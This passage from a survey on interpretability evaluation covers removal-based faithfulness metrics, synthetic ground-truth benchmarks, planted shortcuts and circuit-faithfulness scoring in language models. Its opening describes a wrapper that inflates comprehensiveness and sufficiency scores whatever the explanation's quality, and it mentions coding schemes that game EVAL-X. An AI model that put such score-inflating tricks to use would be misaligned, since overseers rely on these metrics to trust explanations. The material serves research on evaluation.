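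Hsia and colleagues used this freedom to raise scores with the wrapper described in the previous section. If c is the model's confidence in its prediction on the whole text, setting the confidence to zero when the highlighted words are removed gives a comprehensiveness of c, the maximum. Setting it to one on the highlighted words alone gives the best possible sufficiency, 1 − c if the sign is flipped so that higher is better. The two scores add up to one, however poor the explanation is.

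The real wrapper came close to this. On film reviews, it raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on average and sufficiency by 0.05. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the gains were 0.63 and 0.20, and with LIME's explanations the total reached 1.00. Sufficiency had little room to improve on the reviews because the original model's confidence already averaged 85.8% on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness had far more room because the model's confidence still averaged 77.7% without those words.

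Even without such a wrapper, ordinary training can change how a model treats damaged inputs. Blücher and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture. One often failed to recognise a photograph with many patches painted in the average colour, while the other still recognised it confidently. They attribute the difference to the second model's training, which used heavily altered images. The patches look equally unnatural to a person whichever model is used, so human judgment is a poor guide to which operator a model can handle.

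### Retraining, and what the holes reveal

One way to make damaged inputs familiar is to train a new model on them. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall counts in the method's favour.

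ROAR assumes that the retrained model's accuracy shows what the original model relied on. If either "great" or "love" is enough to identify a positive review, the original may use only "great", while a model retrained without "great" can learn to use "love" and lose no accuracy. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR removes it. The new classifier can still get every answer right by using the position of the removed region, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

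They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the correct class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add if the altered image were already known. If the holes are all one obvious colour, the image reveals the whole mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask.

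The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values, for a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the averages.

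When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

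This approach assumes that an average of the neighbours is a good substitute for a missing pixel. In the middle of a black gap, the average is also black apart from the noise, so the problem with x1 in the two-feature example remains.

### Generated replacements

An image generator can produce more convincing replacements. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill hidden regions in microscope images of tissue, where blanks often create out-of-distribution inputs. In experiments by Blücher and colleagues, classifiers remained most confident in the original class when a diffusion model filled the hidden regions. The results were also close to those from a transformer that could skip the missing patches, which is encouraging because skipping a patch adds no artificial content.

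But realistic replacements can hide which features a model uses. Imagine a model that uses only x1, and data in which x2 always equals x1. If a researcher removes x1, a good generator will use x2 to restore the correct value, so the output won't change. It won't change if the researcher removes x2 either. A metric with this operator can't distinguish the correct explanation from one that gives all the credit to x2. In a tissue image, the generator might restore a removed tumour based on the surrounding cells.

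Drawing the replacement from a random training example avoids this by breaking the link between x1 and x2, but it gives the model combinations that never occur in the data. When features are strongly related, an operator cannot both keep the inputs realistic and separate one feature from another.

Generated replacements did badly on text. Hase and colleagues removed random words from inputs to two kinds of language model and compared five ways of removing them by how much accuracy the models kept. The best were the mask symbol and a setting that stops a transformer from attending to the removed words. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further from the training data. This sign may be misleading for generated words, since a natural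 substitute can change what a sentence means, and a model that responds to the new meaning will also lose accuracy.

### Softer removal and models that expect gaps

The metrics in Zhao and Aletras (2023), *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of a word rather than all of it. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the metrics randomly set some of these to zero. For comprehensiveness, a word with an importance score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and for sufficiency it keeps about 80%. This assumes that a word with half its numbers set to zero is something like half a word, and that the sizes of the scores are meaningful, though some methods may be designed only to rank words.

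Zhao and Aletras tested the change by measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates a real method's explanation as better than a random one. It rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Choosing between the two explanations at random would score 0.5, so comprehensiveness ended slightly above chance and sufficiency stayed below it. Chan and colleagues reported far higher diagnosticity for the ordinary metrics on other combinations of data and methods, so diagnosticity seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

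Hase and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they add a copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its words randomly masked, and keep the original label. Masking words at random avoids a problem in ROAR, where the mask itself can reveal the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between operators almost disappeared.

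The explanations' scores often got worse with the retrained models. On the yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points, and the best of many randomly generated explanations fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues conclude that the original scores partly reflected how the models treated unfamiliar inputs, and that nobody should prefer the original models because they seem easier to explain. Retraining can also change how the methods rank. On one dataset, LIME had worse sufficiency than three search methods with the original models, but better sufficiency than all three with the retrained ones.

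Training the model on inputs with features removed is probably the most direct repair, because it lets researchers test the same model that people will use. But the developer has to train the model this way from the start. If a model is already in use, the results describe a retrained replacement. The training may also teach the model to rely on weak clues that it would otherwise ignore. For example, a review reduced to "This movie is" keeps its positive label, so the model learns to guess from whatever is left.

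A developer could train a separate model to grade explanations on masked inputs, leaving the original model unchanged. EVAL-X does this, partly to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, such as highlighting a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple coding schemes that get the best possible EVAL-X scores.

### Whether the rankings agree now

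Rankings have become more consistent within some benchmarks, but no ranking yet holds across benchmarks. The largest improvement comes from Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain, which is the average height of the curve when the least important features are removed first, minus the average height when the most important are removed first. With this measure, their 40 versions of pixel flipping produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

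That consistency isn't guaranteed. In the two-feature example, this measure gives the x2-first ranking a score of 0.07 and the x1-first ranking −0.07 when zero is the replacement value. With 0.5 as the replacement, the scores are −0.13 and 0.13. The measure cancels the average effect of removing features at random, but it can't correct for an operator that leaves an important feature unchanged.

Research groups agree to some extent on how methods rank. Blücher and colleagues placed LRP above the plain gradient, as did Wickstrøm and colleagues when they averaged ranks over all their settings. But Blücher's group placed Shapley values well above LRP, while Wickstrøm's group placed them slightly below it, by much less than the spread across settings. The groups used different models and mostly different data, so both could be right about their own cases. Rong and colleagues also doubt that perfect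 agreement between removal orders is desirable, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

Newer metrics have added to the disagreement. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, group pixels by importance and remove each group separately rather than cumulatively. Their metric correlates at only 0.18 to 0.22 with four older metrics, which correlate with each other at 0.48 on average. They take this as a sign that their metric measures something the others miss. However, it still replaces removed pixels with the image's average colour, so it could share an error with any method that does the same.

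Results from ordinary photographs may not carry over to other kinds of image. For example, a grey patch may be an obvious hole in a photograph of a dog but look like a car park in an aerial image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined whether such results carry over to satellite and aerial images, testing ten metrics on five attribution methods, including occlusion and LIME.

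## When the right answer is built into synthetic data or models

Better removal operators make faithfulness metrics agree more often, but metrics can agree on a wrong explanation. To detect this, researchers need a ground truth, which is an explanation they know is correct because they built the data or the model to make it so. They can build one in three ways, each of which leaves some questions unanswered.

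| What researchers build | What they then know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data generated by a known rule | Which features determine the label | Whether the trained model uses those features |
| A model trained on data with a planted shortcut | That the model relies on the shortcut | What else it relies on, and whether users would find a shortcut nobody had told them about |
| A network built to run a known algorithm | What each internal component does | Whether ordinary trained networks are organised in a similar way |

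### When the model learns a different rule

Many tests with a known rule use graphs, which are nodes joined by edges. Researchers generate random graphs, attach a small pattern to each, such as a house or a ring made of five nodes, and train a graph neural network to tell which pattern a graph contains. In the answer key, the correct explanation for a prediction of "house" is the five nodes of the house.

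Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the network may not use the pattern in the key. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls they listed. The network may learn to recognise only one pattern and give the other answer by default. It may need only part of a pattern, or it may be too inaccurate to have learned the pattern at all. In each case a faithful explanation gets a bad score. A poor method can also get a good score if it does something trivial, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, and those nodes happen to include the pattern.

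In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) showed two of these problems with a graph network made of small decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow at every step. On the house-or-ring task, the network predicted "house" if it found at least five nodes belonging to a house and "ring" otherwise, without ever learning to recognize rings. When they computed importance scores for a ring graph, only one node of the ring scored highly, so the explanation did not match the answer key.

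In another task, the network had to pick out the nodes of a ring attached to a tree. Almost every node with exactly two neighbours was in the ring, so the network classified a node as part of the ring if it was next to a node with two neighbours. It never used the whole ring, although the answer key required the whole ring as the explanation.

Ordinary graph networks can also find a second rule. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three architectures that all reached perfect accuracy on the house-or-ring task. A five-node house has one more edge than a five-node ring, so nodes have 2.08 neighbours on average in every house graph and exactly 2 in every ring graph. A network can therefore get every answer right from the average alone. For one architecture, explanations from a method called CAM scored 0.77 against the original key. Against a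 new key, which marked the nodes with many neighbours, they scored a perfect 1.0. (Random explanations score about 0.5.)

The second rule certainly exists, because it follows from counting edges. It is less certain which network learned which rule, since Fontanesi and colleagues inferred this from the explanations, whose reliability was the original question. On a similar task with a grid pattern, CAM matched the original key better (0.95 against 0.82), but integrated gradients, applied to the same network, matched the new key better (1.0 against 0.86). Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no other information. A more direct check would be to give the network graphs for which the two rules produce different answers, and see which rule its answers follow.

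One could instead fit the answer key to the trained network. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds that when a network labels nodes by their position in a house-shaped pattern, a square or a triangle predicts some labels about as well as the whole house. It proposes searching for the most compact pattern that still predicts the network's answer and using that as the key. But GNNExplainer, a popular explanation method for graphs, also searches for a compact part of the graph that drives the prediction, so a key made this way would share much of that method's definition of a good explanation.

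Faber and colleagues built three new tasks to avoid the pitfalls, and none of the methods they tested did well on all three.

### The dispute over suppressor variables

Even if a model has learned exactly the intended rule, people can disagree about the correct explanation. Suppose a model must predict s, and a disturbance d, unrelated to s, contaminates one of its two inputs:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

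The best model is x1 − x2, which equals s exactly. The feature x2 is called a suppressor variable. It contains no information about s on its own, but it lets the model remove the disturbance from x1. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may still use age to correct the reading.

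If s = 1 and d = 2, then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1. Setting x2 to zero changes the output to 3. A deletion metric that measures the size of the change will therefore count x2 as important.

A metric based on lost accuracy does the same. Suppose s is 1 or −1 equally often, and d has an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The mean squared error is then

- with both features: 0
- with x2 set to zero: the average of d², which is 4
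- with x1 set to zero: the average of (s + d)², which is 1 + 4 = 5

By this measure x2 is almost as important as x1, although x2 alone predicts s no better than chance. The replacement value doesn't cause this, since zero is the average of both features. Retraining, as in ROAR, doesn't fix it either, because a new model trained only on x1 can't separate s from d.

Haufe and colleagues think it is an error to assign importance to x2. They report that gradients, LRP, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressors, and score higher on removal metrics for doing so. A doctor who saw age highlighted might conclude that age is linked to the disease, or reject a good model for using an irrelevant feature. They also point out that in real data the output of x1 − x2 doesn't vary with d. Changing x2 alone creates a combination that the data never contain, because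 any real change in d would also change x1. They propose that an important feature must at least have a statistical association with the target.

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the model, and the model does use x2. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the prediction will be wrong, and whoever investigates will want to know that the model used age. The paper that introduced integrated gradients includes a version of this view as an axiom. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some importance. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but deny that they define a correct explanation.

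If faithfulness means reflecting what the model computes, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, then crediting x2 seems right. Haufe and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who reads the explanation as a statement about the disease. But a benchmark designer has to choose one answer key, and that choice settles the dispute by definition. Every method that credits x2 loses marks if the key contains only features associated with the target, whereas a method that ignores x2 loses marks if the key contains the features the model uses. PatternAttribution, which correctly rejects x2 by Haufe and colleagues' standard in simple linear cases like this one, would do well with the first key and badly with the second.

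### Planting a shortcut and proving that the model takes it

A planted shortcut is a clue that researchers add to the training data, such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of one group of patients. Adding the clue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The dataset's creators had assumed that if a model did well on backgrounds alone, it must rely only on them. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images did well on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), in which Yang and Kim expect a model that classifies backgrounds to rely on an object that matches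 the label. The model could ignore the object and still classify every background correctly.

Their own design makes the original features unreliable:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, no model can then expect an accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, from the original features.
2. Add a clue, such as a watermark, according to the new label.
3. Train a model. If its accuracy is clearly above that limit, it must be using the clue.
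4. Measure the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the region of the clue.

With r = 0.5, the original labels are pure noise and the clue is the only useful information, so the share for an almost perfect model should be close to 100%. The region has to include every place where a clue could appear, because a model can also use a clue's absence. For example, if one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other at the bottom, a model can recognise the second class by the absence of the top watermark.

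Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with watermarks, blurring, noise or changes in colour or brightness as clues. About 70% of the models reached an accuracy above 95%. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods tested, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution on the regions containing the clue, which covered 40% of the image. Evenly spread attribution would have placed 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. In most cases, the share of attribution on the clue did not rise consistently as the models learned to rely on it.

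The same work includes the test with the words "a" and "the" that Lyu and colleagues describe. In this test, Zhou and colleagues examined attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. Although the articles were the only useful words and the model was over 97% accurate, they received just 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

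In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were decoys. In the first run, attention focused exclusively on the useful articles, which would have looked like a great success on its own. But the result didn't hold when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model ten times. Over all 11 runs, the useful articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

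When r is above 0.5, the model can use both the clue and the original image, so the ground truth is no longer obvious. Zhou and colleagues define it using Shapley values of accuracy. For a perfect model, adding the clue before the image raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it after the image raises accuracy from at most r to 1. The average of these gains is at least (1.5 − r)/2. Since the total gain is 0.5, the clue should get a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is at least 70% when r is 0.8.

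This measure is close to SHAP's own definition of importance, so a good result for SHAP would be partly circular. Even so, SHAP's attributions followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for other clues.

### Shortcuts that nobody told the user about

The researchers in these tests know where to look, but people who use explanations to find faults in a model usually don't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of X-rays or dog photographs, so that a model could use it as a shortcut. To verify that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the class the shortcut marked. They called a model "spurious" if more than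 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

They then compared attribution maps using a visual similarity measure that gives two random images a score close to zero. For models that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, the spurious models' maps of tagged images scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The four attribution methods therefore found a visible shortcut in images that contained it. But maps from normal models, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

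The ideal map is open to question. The 85% test shows that adding a tag usually changes the answer, but not that the model ignores the bones when a tag is present. A map that highlights both the tag and the bones could therefore be accurate and still score lower. Zhou and colleagues' random labels rule this out, but they make the task less natural.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps from spurious and normal models on images without the tag, to simulate a user who has never seen it. For three of the methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a real user has no normal model to compare with, and a difference on untagged images doesn't reveal the tag.

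Their experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is better evidence about users. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew that there might be a shortcut. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, and influence functions list the training examples that mattered most. The table gives the median ratings.

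| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only with a warning. TCAV can test for a tag only if somebody thinks to include tags among the concepts. Even without a warning, though, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. Researchers have since run blind investigations of language models with planted behaviours, where the investigators can use many more tools.

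### Networks that run a known program

Planted shortcuts show which inputs a model relies on but very little about its internal steps. To test methods for finding circuits, researchers build networks whose internal algorithm they know. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, without any training. The program is written in a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. For example, a program might compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one component marks each "x", and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) averages the marks. The correct circuit consists of these two components and the connections they use.

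In a compiled network, each variable in the program has its own directions in the activations, and components that the program doesn't need do nothing. Trained networks can use overlapping directions for different variables, divide one step among many components, and contain several components that do the same job.

This favours methods that look for a few separate parts. Suppose a method removes one component at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. In a compiled network with no duplicates, it can find every component the program needs. But if a trained network contains two copies of a component, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so the method misses both, just as occlusion missed A and B in the three-word model. A method could score perfectly on compiled networks and still have this weakness. The artificial activations used to test SAEs raise a similar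 worry.

*AttributionLab* (2023) has the same limitation for input attributions. It says its fully synthetic settings may be "primitive" compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them, but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to make networks with known circuits more realistic. It trains them by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, while forcing them to follow a chosen algorithm:

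1. Assign each variable of the algorithm to a component of the network.
2. Run the network on two inputs, and copy one component's activations from the second run into the first.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output if the corresponding variable had been copied in the same way, and train the network to give that output.
4. Copy the activations of components that have no assigned variable, and train the network so that its output doesn't change.

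The resulting weights look less artificial than compiled ones, and a variable no longer needs its own direction within a component. The method also works for a larger circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". This circuit is modelled on one that researchers had found in an ordinary language model.

InterpBench networks still differ from ordinary models in two ways. The last step trains the spare components to be irrelevant, so the circuit's boundary is sharper than training alone would probably make it. The networks are also trained by copying activations between runs, which is activation patching, the intervention that many circuit-discovery methods use. This trains them to respond to patching exactly as the algorithm prescribes, unlike ordinary networks. A method based on patching may therefore do better on InterpBench than elsewhere,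 even if the weights look natural.

### Whether rankings carry over to ordinary models

The best evidence on whether rankings carry over comes from graph networks, and most of it is discouraging. Chaszczewicz describes a comparison in which the SubgraphX method did best on generated graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets modified so that each had a unique explanation. In another comparison, the best method varied with both the dataset and the network's architecture.

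In *GraphFramEx*, Amara and colleagues found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on more complex graphs. PageRank scores nodes by their position in the graph and uses no information about the model being explained. Its success shows that a method can score well on these benchmarks by finding the planted pattern, without revealing anything about the model. The paper also gives a decision tree for choosing a method, but according to Chaszczewicz, the best method on a new dataset was one that the tree never recommended.

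Some evidence, however, suggests that removal metrics can sometimes substitute for a missing answer key. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on removing or keeping parts of a graph with scores against an answer key, and found strong positive correlations on three datasets. Both kinds of score were computed on the same data, so the result doesn't show that a ranking from synthetic data holds for real data. One of the three datasets was the task with rings attached to trees, where Müller and colleagues' network needed only part of the ring.

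It is hard to test directly whether rankings of methods from synthetic tests hold on ordinary models, because researchers usually have only removal metrics to rank methods there. If the two rankings differ, either the synthetic test or the removal metric could be wrong.

Expert knowledge about real data doesn't fully solve this problem. Several studies of molecules that cause mutations treated a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) as the correct explanation. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in one of the datasets contains this group, so its presence can't distinguish the classes. Just counting how many neighbours the atoms have gave 89% accuracy.

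Failures on synthetic tests probably carry over to real tasks better than successes do. If a method misses the only useful clue in a simple task, there is little reason to trust it on a task with many clues, and both Zhou's and Adebayo's groups found that attributions did poorly on less visible clues such as blur. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run before examining the real model, by training models that must use certain known features and checking that the planned method finds them. If these models share the real model's architecture and most of its data, a success should be more relevant than one on a generic benchmark, but it still wouldn't show that the method can find kinds of clues the developers didn't think to plant.

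## When circuits are found and tested with the same intervention

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit in an ordinary language model by replacing the activations of everything outside it, because the true circuit isn't known. They often find the circuit by replacing activations too, so a fault in the replacement can affect both steps.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Their procedure had five steps:

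1. Choose a task and an output measure. They used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.
2. Write contrasting prompts. They filled the same 15 sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was clearly the right answer.
3. Run the model on a normal prompt, but replace what one head sends onward with its activations from the contrasting prompt. Record how much the logit difference changes.
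4. Keep the heads that matter most, then look for the heads that influence them, working back from the output.
5. Score the circuit. Replace every head outside it with that head's average activation over the contrasting prompts, and measure the logit difference again.

They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others pass this information on, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The usual faithfulness score is

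faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

The circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, so its faithfulness was 87%. But the search and the score had a lot in common:

| | Search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activations from a three-name prompt | Average activations over three-name prompts |
| Prompts | The 15 templates | The same 15 templates |
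| Output measure | Change in logit difference | Logit difference that remains |

A component can therefore go undetected in both steps. The contrasting prompts also call for a name as the next word, so replacing a head's activations with theirs preserves any signal that a name is due. If a head only provided that signal, the search would not find it, and leaving it out of the circuit would not lower the score. Wang and colleagues chose these prompts to isolate the choice between the two names. They also left the model's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, running throughout. When they removed every feed-forward layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore relied heavily on the rest of the model to reach the 87% score.

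Some of their evidence doesn't depend on replacing activations. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they expected the model to make more mistakes if Mary was also mentioned twice. The intact model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an extra sentence mentioned Mary, compared with 0.4% when it mentioned John. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

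They also found that a circuit can be faithful and still lack important components. When they knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. So they added a completeness test, in which the circuit and the full model should react similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost the whole original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was easier to prove incomplete, yet its faithfulness was about 97%, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored it.

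Their third criterion, minimality, requires every component to make a difference. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a network where component A does the whole task, while two other components always add +1 and −1 to the output. Removing either of those two makes the output wrong, so both seem necessary, but removing both changes nothing. The full network and A alone each meet all three criteria.

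### Scores that change with the ablation

Ablation removes information from a component by replacing its activations, and there are many ways to do it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they rescored the indirect-object circuit, ablating individual connections rather than whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Scores fell when they used activations from single contrasting prompts instead of averages, or ablated heads at every word position instead of only where the circuit didn't use them.

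Some variations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at specific word positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. The median score with that method was well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, a score of 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first. They also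 found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave unlike the model on many prompts.

The choice of prompts can also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for small circuits that an automated method found for the same task. One circuit scored only 0.07 when found and tested on sentences about two people, and −0.62 when tested on sentences about three.

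In the compiled network that computes the share of letters so far that are "x", one connection carries only information about each letter's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so substituting activations from another prompt has no effect and the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, which makes the same connection seem essential.

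An earlier benchmark graded three discovery methods based on substitution against an answer key based on zeros, and none of them fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and changed the key to match the substitution. All three methods then scored perfectly. This shows that the methods can recover the circuit defined by the ablation they use, but it doesn't show whether working out positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation.

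### Context distortion

A researcher who has settled on an ablation can still choose the wrong circuit, because the ablation also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

To test whether choosing circuits by score alone could lead to the wrong choice, they edited known circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others. They judged each edited circuit by its answers on new prompts, usually by how often these matched the intact model's. With ordinary resampling, which takes replacement activations from another prompt, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four tasks in pretrained language models. On a task about comparing years, replacing activations with zeros instead raised this error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits wrongly scored as better were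 25.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

They then compared circuits from four automated discovery methods on the same four tasks, again with ordinary resampling:

| Discovery method | Pairs where the score preferred the worse circuit | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

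The losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each circuit on 100 test prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Many of these errors involve nearly equal circuits. Some may arise because the score compares whole probability distributions while the behavioural test counts answers. The errors are more serious with zeros, where the score ranked the worse Edge-SP circuit higher in 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of 11.8 points.

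To test whether distortion was responsible, the researchers selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each error. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set corrected the preference on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the errors, but it would be stronger if we also knew how often the same search could overturn a correct preference.

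### Which circuit, and compared how?

Researchers also compare circuits, for example to see whether two models solve a task in the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

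When Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads in each model, the two models seemed to share much of their circuitry. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections instead. Much of the agreement between the top-ten lists came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule, such as always taking the lowest-numbered head, can put the same heads on both lists even if the circuits have little in common. The overlap between the lists fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

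Other results held up better. The circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single-rule proofs. A fault that damages the model in general would not easily produce such a selective effect.

### The subspace illusion

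A head or layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also look for the direction in its activations that represents one of them. They patch along a direction by changing only the activations' component in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

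Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

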